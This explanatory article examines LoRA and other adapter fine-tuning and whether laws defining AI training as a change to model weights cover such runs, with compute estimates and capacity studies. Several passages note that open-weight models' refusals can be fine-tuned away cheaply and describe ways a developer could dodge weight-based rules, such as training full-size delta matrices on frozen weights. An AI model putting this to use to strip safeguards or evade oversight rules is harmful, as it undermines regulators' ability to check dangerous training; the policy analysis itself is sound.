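# Adapter and LoRA fine-tuning under rules that define AI training as changing a model's weights

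## Adapters, model weights and rules that define training

Adapter fine-tuning methods change what a trained AI model does without changing the model's own weights, or parameters. They train a small set of extra numbers, called an adapter, which is then run together with the model. The best-known method is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which a team at Microsoft introduced in 2021. Since then, lawmakers and treaty drafters have begun to regulate AI through its training, and some of them define training as any computation that changes a model's parameters. It is unclear whether that definition covers adapters, since the model's original parameters stay the same. Adapters also need so little computation that a limit designed for the largest training runs may never apply to them.

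### Models, weights and the stages of training

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The strengths are numbers called weights. The weights and a few other learned numbers make up the model's parameters. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines parameters as the numerical components that a model learns from data and that determine how it turns an input into an output. In ordinary usage, "weights" and "parameters" are interchangeable. A language model's weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has the file and enough suitable chips can run the model.

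Training software sets a model's weights by repeatedly feeding the model examples, measuring how wrong its output is, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error. The first and most expensive stage, pretraining, uses an enormous amount of general data, which for language models is mostly text. Pretraining a leading model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

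Post-training is any training that comes after pretraining. It includes fine-tuning, which continues training on additional data, such as a hospital's radiological images or a law firm's contracts, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good outputs and penalises bad ones. Both are technically similar to pretraining. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) point out that pretraining and fine-tuning rely on the same fundamental operations and differ only in the amount of training, the type of data and the effects.

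Inference is the use of a trained model, such as when a person types a question and the model computes an answer. The chips read the model's weights without changing them. Models that reason at length before answering can use a great deal of computation on one hard problem, and developers now get a good part of their gains this way.

The common measure of this work is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication. Training compute is the total number of these steps that a rule counts as part of training a model. For large models, the totals are so big that people write them as powers of ten. Chip makers quote speed in FLOP per second, which is easy to confuse with a total in FLOP, a count of steps regardless of how long they take.

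Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Some are behaviors that the developer trains into the weights, mainly refusal. Others are separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs. How effective either kind is depends largely on who has the weights. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights and gives customers access through a website or programming interface, sometimes with a fine-tuning service that trains the model for them on the developer's servers. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run the model without the screening programs, and fine-tune the refusals away. Bengio and colleagues note that the developer cannot recall the weights once they are public.

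### Defining training by what happens to the weights

A law that regulates training has to define it. The obvious way is to use the fact, described above, that training changes a model's weights while inference does not. Under a weight-update definition, a computation is legally training if it changes or optimises a model's parameters.

The idea is explicit in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants states to halt progress towards superhuman AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) counts any process that optimises an AI's parameters, including fine-tuning, as a training run. It does not count prompting (writing better instructions for an unchanged model).

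Defining training as a change to a model's weights lets drafters restrict the making of new capabilities while leaving existing systems in use. This matters commercially, and for open-weight models there may be no alternative. Scher and colleagues concede that states cannot feasibly stop people from running models whose weights are already public, but think that states can prevent large modifications to them. Writing that compromise into a rule requires a test that separates running a model from modifying it.

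The test also refers to a physical event that an inspector might be able to observe. Training repeatedly rewrites the weights in a chip's memory, so Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that monitoring changes in memory could help distinguish training from other work, though they say the method still needs development. This gives the test an advantage over tests based on a developer's intentions or on what counts as a "new" model, since neither of these leaves a trace in the hardware.

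The definition also works well with a compute threshold. Once a drafter has settled which computations count as training, duties can begin when the total FLOP spent on them passes a set amount. The European Union's AI Act does roughly this, since it presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Such thresholds are based on scaling laws, the observation that models trained with more compute tend to perform better. Pistillo and Villalobos call them simple and clean, "albeit imprecise". Scher and colleagues would rather limit training by the capabilities of the finished system, but fall back on compute because nobody can confidently predict those capabilities before training.

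Compute thresholds are common in the policy literature. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements, several of which include a threshold. According to the paper, enforcing a threshold requires some form of monitoring for every combination of AI chips large enough to break the rule. Domestic regulation has tended to take a similar approach. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) calls compute governance as practised so far "a governance of training" and reviews three regimes: the AI Act, the American Executive Order 14110 (since revoked) and the emerging British approach. None attaches a duty to inference.

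Ansari considers that a defect, because if a model can gain ability from longer reasoning, or from software that lets it use tools and keep notes, a rule confined to training misses part of what makes the model dangerous. Ansari's earlier paper, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), warns that the line between training and inference may stop being a reliable boundary for governance as inference-time methods and fine-tuning grow stronger. Most of that debate has been about inference, where capability can change even though the weights clearly do not. Adapters raise a different problem, because it is unclear whether the computation they involve counts as training or inference.

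### What an adapter changes

Ordinary, or full, fine-tuning adjusts every weight in a model and produces a second file as large as the original. This wastes storage when a company wants many specialised versions of one model. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters and a 350-gigabyte file. A hundred fully fine-tuned copies would take up about 35 terabytes.

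LoRA freezes the model's original weights, so training cannot alter them, and trains a pair of small matrices (tables of numbers) for each large matrix to be adapted. At run time, the input passes through both the frozen matrix and the small pair, and the software adds the two results. "LoRA: Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models" describes a set-up in which the trained part of GPT-3 came to 35 megabytes, a ten-thousandth of the original model's size. A hundred specialised versions would need about 354 gigabytes in total because they all share the same frozen model.

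That frozen model is the base model, and the trained addition is the adapter. Hu and colleagues reserve the word "adapter" for older methods that insert extra layers into the network, but common usage now includes LoRA. An operator can load an adapter, remove it, or swap it for another while the base model stays in memory. An operator can also merge the adapter by adding its contribution to the base weights and saving the result. This produces a single weight file of the usual size, and the merged model runs as fast as a fully fine-tuned one.

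The first difficulty for a weight-update definition is that the original weight file does not change before merging. An inspector who compared it byte for byte before and after the training would find no difference, although the system as a whole now answers differently. Engineers' descriptions do little to settle whether this counts as changing the weights, because they support both answers. Hu and colleagues write that the pretrained weights stay frozen, and also that their method trains the network's layers "indirectly". Their paper presents the small matrices as a compact way of writing down a change to the large ones. *PLoRA* (2025), a paper on running many LoRA jobs at once, likewise describes the method as adding "weight updates" to a weight matrix and, a few lines later, as updating only the two small matrices. In a statute, the choice between these descriptions could determine whether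 anyone has to report the training run.

The second difficulty concerns the threshold. Fine-tuning usually takes a small fraction of the compute used for pretraining, and adapter runs are often at the low end of that range, but the change in behaviour may still be large. Models learn refusals in post-training, which helps explain why a little more post-training can undo them. Bengio and colleagues list undoing earlier safety fine-tuning among the ways malicious users can use open-weight models for harm. They also report that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples written by a stronger model.

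How much fine-tuning adds to a model's capabilities is disputed. Pistillo and Villalobos plot test scores against training compute for three families of language models, each fine-tuned with less than a tenth of the original compute, and conclude that the effect on capabilities can be significant, particularly on narrow tasks. But they also report the prevailing opinion that fine-tuning usually modifies a model's general capabilities without raising them much, which is one reason people have often thought it needed no immediate oversight. Both could be true, since a fine-tune that adds nothing to a model's general ability may still remove its refusals or improve one dangerous skill. A total in FLOP doesn't show which of these has happened.

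### One fine-tune in numbers

For example, a developer might pretrain a language model with 70 billion parameters, like one of Meta's Llama models, on about 15 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). The model is dense, meaning that it uses all its parameters to process every piece of text. Someone then fine-tunes it with LoRA on 10 million tokens, perhaps as much text as a hundred books. The adapter has rank 16, which determines how thin its small matrices are and therefore how much they can hold. It covers all the linear layers, the large matrices that contain nearly all of the model's weights.

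| | Pretraining | Adapter run |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 15 trillion | 10 million |
| Numbers trained | 70 billion | about 207 million |
| File size at two bytes per number | about 140 gigabytes | about 0.4 gigabytes |
| Compute | about 6 × 10^24 FLOP | roughly 3 to 4 × 10^18 FLOP |

The compute figures are estimates based on the usual rule of thumb of about six operations per parameter per token, with some allowance for the work saved by freezing the weights. By this estimate, the base model's training compute is similar to that of two open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, which Scher and colleagues put at about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The adapter run uses less than a millionth of the base model's compute.

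Scher and colleagues also estimate that sixteen of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips would need two years to perform 10^24 operations under realistic but optimistic assumptions. At that rate, the pretraining would take those chips more than twelve years, and the adapter run would take about four minutes. A real adapter run would use the chips less efficiently but would still easily finish within an afternoon.

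Anyone writing or applying a rule for adapters must make several decisions, and the early ones constrain the later ones. They first need some idea of what an adapter with 207 million parameters can and cannot teach a model with 70 billion. They then have to decide whether training the adapter counts legally as changing the model's weights, and if so, whether it counts before the adapter is merged into the model or only afterward. If the training run counts, they must decide whether to measure its compute as the new operations alone, those plus the 6 × 10^24 operations that went into the base model, or the sum of many small runs by the same person. They must also decide how to classify pretraining that a developer might do through a long succession of low-rank updates, each of which looks like a modest adapter on its own.

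A regulator choosing a threshold then needs evidence of how much of the model's safety training a run of this size removes and what dangerous skills it can add. That evidence determines whether any compute figure could separate the fine-tunes that matter from the enormous number that do not, or whether the threshold must be based on something else.

Enforcement depends on where the training takes place. An inspector at a data centre has to distinguish a few minutes of undeclared adapter training from serving users. A company that offers a fine-tuning service has the customer's data and the resulting adapter on its own servers, and must decide what to check and whom to refuse. A developer about to publish weights has to consider what strangers could turn the model into with a few hours of fine-tuning, because the weights can't be recalled once they are published. The operators of public collections,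 where users upload adapters for others to download, hold files that have already been trained, so a rule about training may apply to them only indirectly or not at all. Whoever drafts the rules must therefore decide how much to regulate through a rule on weight changes and how much through rules on release, distribution and use.

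## How adapters work and how much they can learn

A language model does most of its work by multiplying lists of numbers by large matrices. Each list, x, encodes a piece of text at some stage of processing, and each matrix, W, turns it into a new list, Wx. Full fine-tuning replaces W with W + ΔW, where ΔW is a table of changes with as many entries as W itself. LoRA allows only changes that one can write as the product of two thin matrices, B and A:

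W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If W has m rows and n columns, then B has m rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns. The number r is the rank. The user also chooses the constant α, which sets how strongly the adapter acts. Dividing α by r keeps early training about the same at any rank.

The product BA has the same dimensions as W and usually contains no zeros, so a LoRA update changes nearly every weight in the matrix. But every row of BA is a mixture of the r rows of A. A rank-16 adapter can therefore pick out at most 16 features of the matrix's input and push the output in at most 16 directions. Hu and colleagues expected this to be enough because they hypothesized that adapting a trained model to a new task takes changes of low "intrinsic rank". On GPT-3, they found that a rank of one or two could suffice for matrices whose full rank was 12,288.

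### Training, saving and merging

Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B. Their product is zero, so at first the adapted model behaves exactly like the base model. The software then runs a batch of examples through the model. In each adapted layer, it computes Wx as usual and adds (α/r)B(Ax). It compares the model's output with the desired output and works backward through the layers to find the gradient, which measures how much the error would change if each trainable number changed slightly.

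He, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*, write out the gradients for the two small matrices. Let G stand for the gradient that full fine-tuning would compute for the whole matrix W. Up to notation, they are:

gradient for B = (α/r)GAᵀ

gradient for A = (α/r)BᵀG

(The raised T means the matrix is flipped, so its rows become columns.) Since B starts at zero, the gradient for A is also zero at first, and only B changes in the first step. A starts to change once B is no longer zero. W has no update rule, and the software never has to compute G itself, only the much smaller products.

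W still shapes what the adapter learns. The error signal has to pass back through the frozen matrices to reach adapters in earlier layers, so each training step uses the base weights in both the forward and backward passes. This dependence on W is also why an adapter trained on one base model is generally useless on another. He and colleagues describe the adapter as essentially a gradient compressor, because it compresses the change that full fine-tuning would have made to W into r dimensions and then expands it. This gives some support to the view that LoRA trains W "indirectly".

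The biggest practical saving is memory. Training software usually keeps several extra numbers for every parameter it trains, and with LoRA it keeps them only for A and B. Hu and colleagues report that memory use during GPT-3 training fell from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes.

When training ends, the software saves A and B for every adapted matrix, along with settings such as α. If the operator keeps adapters separate from the base weights, one server can answer requests for different adapters in the same batch. The operator can instead merge an adapter by computing W + (α/r)BA once and storing the result in place of W. An operator who has kept the adapter can later subtract (α/r)BA to recover W, then merge a different adapter.

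A merged file looks like any other weight file, but someone who also has the original weights can find evidence of the adapter by subtracting one file from the other. For a rank-16 adapter, the difference in each matrix will have a rank of at most 16, apart from rounding errors.

### The size of an adapter

A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a common size in models of about 7 billion parameters, has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, B and A have 4,096 × 16 entries each, or 131,072 in total, which is 0.8% of the original. For an m × n matrix, a rank-r adapter has r(m + n) parameters. At a fixed rank, doubling a model's width therefore doubles the adapter but quadruples the matrix, so the adapter's share shrinks as models get wider.

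The 70-billion-parameter model in the running example has 80 layers. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, list the seven matrices to which engineers usually apply LoRA in each layer of such a model. Four belong to the attention mechanism, which moves information between positions in the text (query, key, value and output). The others (gate, up and down) belong to the feed-forward block, also called the MLP, which processes each position separately. With the dimensions of Meta's Llama 3 70B, the count for one layer is:

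| Matrices | Dimensions | Rank-16 parameters in each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query, output | 8,192 and 8,192 | 262,144 | 524,288 |
| Key, value | 8,192 and 1,024 | 147,456 | 294,912 |
| Gate, up, down | 8,192 and 28,672 | 589,824 | 1,769,472 |
| One layer | | | 2,588,672 |

Across eighty layers, the adapter has 207,093,760 parameters, about 0.3% as many as the base model. It would have 13 million at rank 1 and 3.3 billion at rank 256, so LoRA adapters for the same base model can differ greatly in size.

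### Adapters that do not merge, and bases that are not quite frozen

LoRA's predecessor was the bottleneck adapter. In *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019) inserted two adapters into every layer of BERT, an early language model. Each adapter shrinks a list of d numbers to m numbers, applies a nonlinear function, expands the result back to d numbers and adds it to the original list. It has 2md + d + m parameters. With d = 4,096 and m = 16, that is 135,184, almost the same as the LoRA adapter for a square matrix of that width. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, the adapted model scored 80.0 on average, against 80.4 for full fine-tuning. The number of parameters trained was equal to 3.6% of the model's parameter count.

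A bottleneck adapter can't be merged into the model's weights because it contains a nonlinear function. Two matrix multiplications in a row are equivalent to multiplying by a single matrix, which is why BA can be merged into W, but no single matrix can reproduce two multiplications with a nonlinear step between them. The adapter therefore always remains a separate, visible part of the network and takes time to run. Hu and colleagues measured a slowdown of 21 to 30% on a small GPT-2 model when it handled one short request at a time, but only 2 to 3% on large batches. Houlsby and colleagues, whose method gave adapters their name, also trained new values for the parameters of the model's layer normalisation, a rescaling step, so even their method did not keep every original parameter in use.

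Many LoRA runs start from a quantised base model, whose weights the user has rounded to fewer bits to save memory. *QLoRA* (2023) introduced the standard method. The software stores the frozen weights in 4 bits each and converts them to 16-bit numbers for each multiplication. The LoRA matrices stay in a 16-bit format, as *Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods for Portuguese Question Answering* (2026) explains. At 4 bits, the weights of the 70-billion-parameter example model take up about 35 gigabytes instead of 140. Li, Zhang and Giannakis (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models*, cite a demonstration in which a 65-billion-parameter model could be fine-tuned on one chip with 48 gigabytes of memory. They also give a rule of thumb of 16 gigabytes per billion parameters for full fine-tuning, or about 1.1 terabytes for the example model.

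Quantising the base model changes almost every stored weight through rounding before any training happens, although the model learns nothing from this. Quantisation also makes merging harder, because the operator must either convert the base back to 16 bits before adding BA or round the sum again and lose part of the adapter's effect.

Some LoRA variants alter the base more deliberately. *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares more than a dozen methods, including PiSSA, in which the adapter starts out holding the most important components of W. The software subtracts those components from the frozen matrix, so the sum stays the same but the frozen matrix is no longer the original. The advantage of such variants over plain LoRA is doubtful. In more than 3,000 experiments on 20 of them, He and colleagues found that LoRA with a well-chosen learning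 rate (the size of each training step) matched or beat most.

### Capacity, measured in bits

The most useful account of what an adapter can learn is *LoRA Without Regret*, written by John Schulman and others at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025. It treats training as storing information. Earlier research estimated that neural networks can store about 2 bits per parameter. A language model typically fails to predict about 1 bit of information per token of training text, and the total over one pass through the data is an upper bound on what the model would need to store to memorise it. On these figures, an adapter has enough capacity for its training data until the data contains about two tokens for each of the adapter's parameters.

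The adapter in the running example can store about 414 million bits, and its 10 million training tokens contain at most about 10 million bits, so it has about forty times as much capacity as memorising them all would take. The true margin is probably larger, because learning a general skill takes less storage than memorising every example. But by the same arithmetic, the adapter has only 0.3% of the base model's capacity, so it could not hold anything like the general knowledge the base model gains in pretraining.

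Schulman's team tested the idea on models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, using ranks from 1 to 512 and searching for the best learning rate in each condition. They trained on one dataset of instructions and one of worked reasoning, and compared how well the models predicted text. High-rank adapters followed the same learning curve as full fine-tuning. Lower-rank adapters followed it at first, then improved more slowly, and this slowdown came sooner at lower ranks. On small and medium datasets of the kind common in post-training, LoRA therefore did as well as full fine-tuning, and each pass took slightly more than two-thirds as much arithmetic.

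The result holds only when the learning rate is about ten times higher than for full fine-tuning and the adapter covers all the large matrices, especially those in the feed-forward blocks. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, an adapter confined to the attention matrices did worse than one of about the same size (roughly 250 million parameters) in the feed-forward blocks. In some settings, LoRA also did worse than full fine-tuning when each training step averaged over a large batch of examples, and raising the rank did not fix this.

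Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured adapters' capacity directly by training them to memorise sequences of random tokens. These sequences contain no pattern to learn, so any improvement in prediction must come from storage. On a base model of 2.2 million parameters, full fine-tuning stored 3.95 bits per parameter, a rank-16 adapter 3.4 and a rank-1 adapter 2.4. On a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, a rank-1 adapter stored 2.0 bits per parameter, and the figure was still rising when training stopped. Adapters on the feed-forward matrices stored 50% more than adapters of the same size on the attention matrices.

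If those rates hold for a 70-billion-parameter model, which nobody has checked, the example adapter's 0.4-gigabyte file could store between 50 and 90 megabytes of arbitrary information, enough for many books of compressed text. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) also reports that capacity is finite and grows with rank, but it finds that low-rank adapters can store more per parameter, whereas Tan and colleagues found that they store less. The two tests had adapters memorise different things, and Tan and colleagues trained for far longer than anyone does in practice. Still, 2 bits per parameter looks like a reasonable working figure.

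### Supervised training compared with full fine-tuning

The best-known evidence that LoRA does not match full fine-tuning comes from Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on code and mathematics, using full fine-tuning and LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256 on all the large matrices, and searched for the best learning rate for each method. After 20 billion tokens of Python code, full fine-tuning solved 26.3% of a set of programming problems. The best LoRA model solved 22.4%, about what full fine-tuning had reached after 4 billion tokens. The gap was wider in mathematics, where full fine-tuning scored 29.3% and LoRA scored 20.3%.

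The capacity argument predicts this. A rank-256 adapter on that model has about 640 million parameters and room for about 1.3 billion bits, far less than 20 billion tokens contain. Biderman and colleagues also found that the weight changes made by full fine-tuning had a rank 10 to 100 times higher than that of a typical adapter. Anyone who wants to teach a model a whole new field from raw text still has a reason to train all the weights.

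Biderman and colleagues' results on a smaller dataset are harder to reconcile with the argument. After four passes through 73 million tokens of programming questions and answers, the rank-16 model solved 35.8% of the test problems, the rank-64 model 41.7% and the rank-256 model 49.8%, which matched the best result of full fine-tuning. The rank-16 adapter has about 40 million parameters, so by the 2-bit rule it would have been nearly full. But the rank-64 adapter should have had four times the capacity it needed, and it still did much worse than full fine-tuning. Counting bits seems to show when an adapter is clearly too small, but it doesn't guarantee that a larger one will learn efficiently. Part of the disagreement may also come from the measures used, since Thinking Machines Lab measured text prediction and Biderman and colleagues counted working programs. On a general mixture of chat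 and other tasks, Biderman and colleagues found that even low ranks matched full fine-tuning.

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) found a small but real gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They used four datasets from customers of Baseten, which hosts AI models, and nine base models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Each run trained on 5,000 examples for one pass. Full fine-tuning was at least as good as rank-64 LoRA in all 72 matched comparisons, but LoRA achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement, and the difference narrowed as the models grew. When they varied the rank on two of the models, gains levelled off at about 64. Rank 16 was worse by 0.003 to 0.006 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits), but they did not check whether this difference affected performance on the customers' tasks.

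Other comparisons also favor full fine-tuning. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) cites earlier work in which adapters scored about 2 points lower on average across more than 100 language tasks. It also describes a re-test which found that early reports of parity had often used the same data to choose the best version of a model and to score it. With separate data and 10 to 20 repetitions, the adapters trailed by 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points on tasks with more than 1,000 training examples. In *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026), LoRA brought a small Qwen model to the same stage of a reasoning curriculum as full fine-tuning, but took 56% more training steps at rank 8 and 13% more at rank 64. That comparison used only one run per method.

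For a run like the one in the example, with 10 million tokens on a 70-billion-parameter model, the evidence suggests that an adapter would achieve most of the improvement that changing the weights directly would, and on many tasks nearly all of it.

### Reinforcement learning needs even less room

Thinking Machines Lab argues that with the usual methods of reinforcement learning, each scored attempt supplies about 1 bit of information, however long the answer is. Its training run on a set of mathematics problems used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, or 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 3 million parameters, nearly ten times the number of bits. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model known for learning to reason through reinforcement learning, was trained on 5.3 million attempts, and by this count the information from them would also fit in a low-rank adapter.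 In the company's experiments, rank 1 matched full fine-tuning on mathematics. A Qwen3 model trained on harder problems also developed behaviors such as backtracking and checking its own work, both with adapters and with full fine-tuning.

Yin and colleagues are less optimistic about LoRA. They trained small reasoning models derived from DeepSeek-R1 and report that average scores rose from 40.5 before training to 42.5 with rank-32 LoRA or 44.9 with full fine-tuning. They also found that rank 1 severely limited what the models learned. However, their main comparison used the same learning rate for every method. If LoRA needs a rate ten times higher than full fine-tuning, as Thinking Machines Lab found, this choice put LoRA at a disadvantage, and the result is weaker evidence against rank 1 than it first appears.

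Morris and colleagues made adapters much smaller with TinyLoRA, which builds its update from a handful of trained numbers and a set of fixed matrices. The software derives these matrices from the base weights or draws them at random. With 13 trained parameters, 26 bytes in all, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 76% to 91% on grade-school mathematics problems. Supervised training with the same 13 parameters reached only 83%, and in general it needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to do as well. On six mathematics benchmarks, most of them harder, training 196 parameters gave 87% of the average improvement from full fine-tuning.

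Twenty-six bytes are too few to teach a model arithmetic, so the training must mostly have drawn out ability that the model already had. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining, and Llama models needed more parameters for the same task. Even so, the experiment shows that an adapter's size is a poor guide to how much it changes a model's performance. It also makes the distinction between separate and merged adapters less clear. The software that generated the practice answers could not run such small adapters, so Morris and colleagues merged the current adapter into the weights at every training step and used the merged model to write the answers.

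The training method also affects what an adapter retains of its data. Tan and colleagues planted secret numbers in a task's training records and compared supervised training with reinforcement learning. The supervised adapter stored 92% of the information in two-digit secrets. The reinforcement learning adapter stored none, because reinforcement learning can reward only what the model produces, and the model rarely or never guessed a secret.

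### What LoRA does to the rest of the model

An adapter that matches full fine-tuning on a test may still have changed the model in a different way. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* using singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into a set of directions ranked by how strongly the matrix acts along each. Full fine-tuning slightly adjusted the directions already present in the base model. LoRA added strong new directions that resembled none of the originals, which the paper calls intruder dimensions. These appeared in RoBERTa, a small language model, and in 7-billion-parameter Llama models. In one of the Llama models, they appeared at ranks up to at least 256 but not at a rank of 2,048.

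Fine-tuning usually makes a model somewhat worse at things outside the new task, which researchers call forgetting. The new directions, or intruder dimensions, cause some of it. When Shuttleworth and colleagues weakened the strongest intruder dimension in each matrix of a Llama model that LoRA had trained on mathematics, they undid a third of the forgetting and lowered accuracy on the task by only 0.1%.

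LoRA still tends to forget less than full fine-tuning. When Biderman and colleagues trained models on 20 billion tokens of code, the rank-256 LoRA model scored 61.7% on tests of common sense and school science, and the fully fine-tuned model scored 54.5%. Shuttleworth and colleagues saw the same pattern even when both methods had learned the new task equally well, although LoRA could forget more when the learning rate was too high. Someone who uses an adapter to change one behaviour can therefore often expect the model to keep its other abilities.

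The advantage reversed when they trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, merging each adapter into the weights before starting the next. Each round added new intruder dimensions, and the model lost its earlier skills faster than a model fully fine-tuned on the same tasks. The problem was worst at the lowest ranks. A developer who wanted to build a large change from many small merged adapters would have to overcome it.

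## Deciding whether training an adapter changes the model's weights

Training the adapter in the running example sets the values of 207 million new numbers and leaves the 70 billion old ones unchanged. Whether a weight-update definition covers that run depends on what the drafter meant by "the model's weights", which can be read in at least three ways. On the stored-file reading, the weights are the numbers in the base model's file, which the run doesn't change. On the running-model reading, they are all the learned numbers that produce the output, including the adapter's matrices A and B, which the run trains. On the equivalence reading, the law should treat merged and unmerged LoRA adapters alike because they compute the same function.

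### The stored-file reading

Engineers' descriptions of LoRA give some support to the reading that training an adapter does not change the model's weights. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026), a paper on image generators, describes LoRA as keeping the base model fixed, with trained weights that people can store and share separately. Someone can therefore publish an adapter without altering or distributing any of the base model's weights. Compliance with this reading is also easy to check, because an inspector can compare hashes of the base file (short fingerprints that change if any byte changes) from before and after the run. Where a rule carries penalties, many courts resolve doubts about its wording in favour of the accused, which would help a defendant who left the base weights unchanged.

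Taken literally, though, the reading also exempts full fine-tuning. Training software loads a copy of the weights into memory, changes the copy and usually saves it under a new name, so the original file survives any kind of training. To avoid this result, a defender of the reading would have to compare the weights at the start of the run with those at the end, wherever they were stored. That test would cover full fine-tuning but not LoRA, and it would leave a much larger gap.

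A developer could freeze all 70 billion weights of the example model and train only 70 billion new numbers that start at zero, giving each frozen matrix W a matrix of changes, ΔW, of the same size. The gradient for ΔW is the same as the gradient for W, so the run would learn essentially what full fine-tuning learns, though it would use some extra memory. The base file would still match its hash. A developer could even hide a pretraining run this way by freezing random weights and training the changes to them.

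Comparing bytes also flags changes that aren't training, such as rounding the weights to quantise a model. It is a poor test for a rule about new capabilities, because it counts rounding as a weight change but misses a fine-tune with 70 billion trained numbers.

The unchanged base does have a legal use. Hacker and Holweg (2025), in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, point out that keeping the base version lets people check whether a harmful output comes from the original model or from someone's customisation. With a separate LoRA adapter, the check only requires switching the adapter off. This helps establish who is responsible for a change, but it is little help in determining whether there was one.

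### The running-model reading

A model with a LoRA adapter computes each answer using the original weights W and the adapter matrices A and B. If all three count as the model's parameters, then optimising A and B optimises some of the model's parameters, and the fine-tuning run is training.

Technical surveys tend to classify adapters as changes to a model's parameters. Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026), in *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance*, sort 48 techniques by what they change, how long the change lasts and several other properties. They class LoRA as a "parametric update" that affects part of the model and that users can swap out, and they put prompting and retrieval in a separate class, context injection. *Manipulating Transformer-Based Models* (2025) also discusses bottleneck adapters and LoRA under parameter changes,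 separately from interventions on a model's internal signals.

This is evidence of how specialists use the words, but it is not decisive. Afdideh and colleagues also list weights and adapters separately among the things regulatory documents might record about a modification. They complain that "fine-tuning" can mean a full update, a partial update or adapter training.

Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025) note in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* that LoRA can affect every parameter of the base model. In their experiments on Qwen models, the adapters had less than 0.5% as many parameters as the base, yet even short training on small datasets could badly damage the models' general abilities. Modest changes to the training procedure nearly eliminated the problem. If rules regulate weight changes because they alter what a model can do,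 adapter training belongs in the same category.

Nobody disputes that pretraining changes weights, though it begins by creating parameters and filling them with random numbers. An adapter run does the same on a smaller scale. Attaching the untrained A and B creates a network of about 70.2 billion parameters, and training then adjusts 207 million of them. This is a reason to say that the run changes parameters rather than only adding them, even though A and B did not exist when the base developer finished training and no parameter that existed then has moved.

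Deciding where the model ends is harder, because a chatbot's answers also depend on its temperature (a setting for randomness), on documents that a search tool finds, and often on a second model that screens the output. The running-model reading therefore needs a limit, such as counting only the learned numbers inside the network that computes the output. This limit excludes the temperature because a person chooses it, the documents because they are input, and the screening model because it is another network.

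Soft prompts are still hard to classify. A soft prompt is a list of numbers, trained by gradient descent, that the software places in front of the user's text where ordinary words would go. It enters the network as input, but people train, store and reuse it much as they would a small adapter.

### The equivalence reading

For any input x,

(W + (α/r)BA)x = Wx + (α/r)B(Ax)

The left side is what a merged model computes, and the right side is what the base model computes with a separate adapter. Apart from rounding errors, the two give the same output for every input. It would be strange for the law to treat them differently because of how an operator arranged the files.

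Merging the example adapter takes about 2 × 10^12 operations, less than a millionth of the arithmetic used to train it, and involves no further learning. If only merged adapters counted as weight changes, the legal status of the whole training run would depend on this small step. An operator could avoid the rule by keeping the adapter separate and accepting slightly slower answers. Morris and colleagues merged their tiny adapters at every training step because of a limitation in their software, which is a poor reason to regulate them differently.

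A strict reader who judges each step separately might count neither as training. Training the adapter uses data and an optimiser but, on the stored-file reading, changes none of the model's weights. Merging the adapter then changes nearly all of them, but only by multiplication and addition, without data or an optimiser. This reader would conclude that the model's weights had changed without any training.

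The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) avoid this result for merged models. When a developer creates a model by combining weights, the computation used to train those weights counts towards the new model's cumulative total.

Because merged and separate adapters are equivalent, rules should treat them the same way, but a drafter could do that by exempting both. The argument for covering both also depends on counting a merged adapter as a change to the weights. That is difficult to deny, since merging changes nearly every number in the adapted matrices.

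### Adapters that cannot merge, and prompts that act like updates

The equivalence argument doesn't apply to bottleneck adapters, because their nonlinear function prevents merging, so there is no merged version to compare them with. Yet they can serve the same purpose as LoRA adapters of about the same size. A rule that covered only LoRA would let developers avoid it by adding a nonlinear function.

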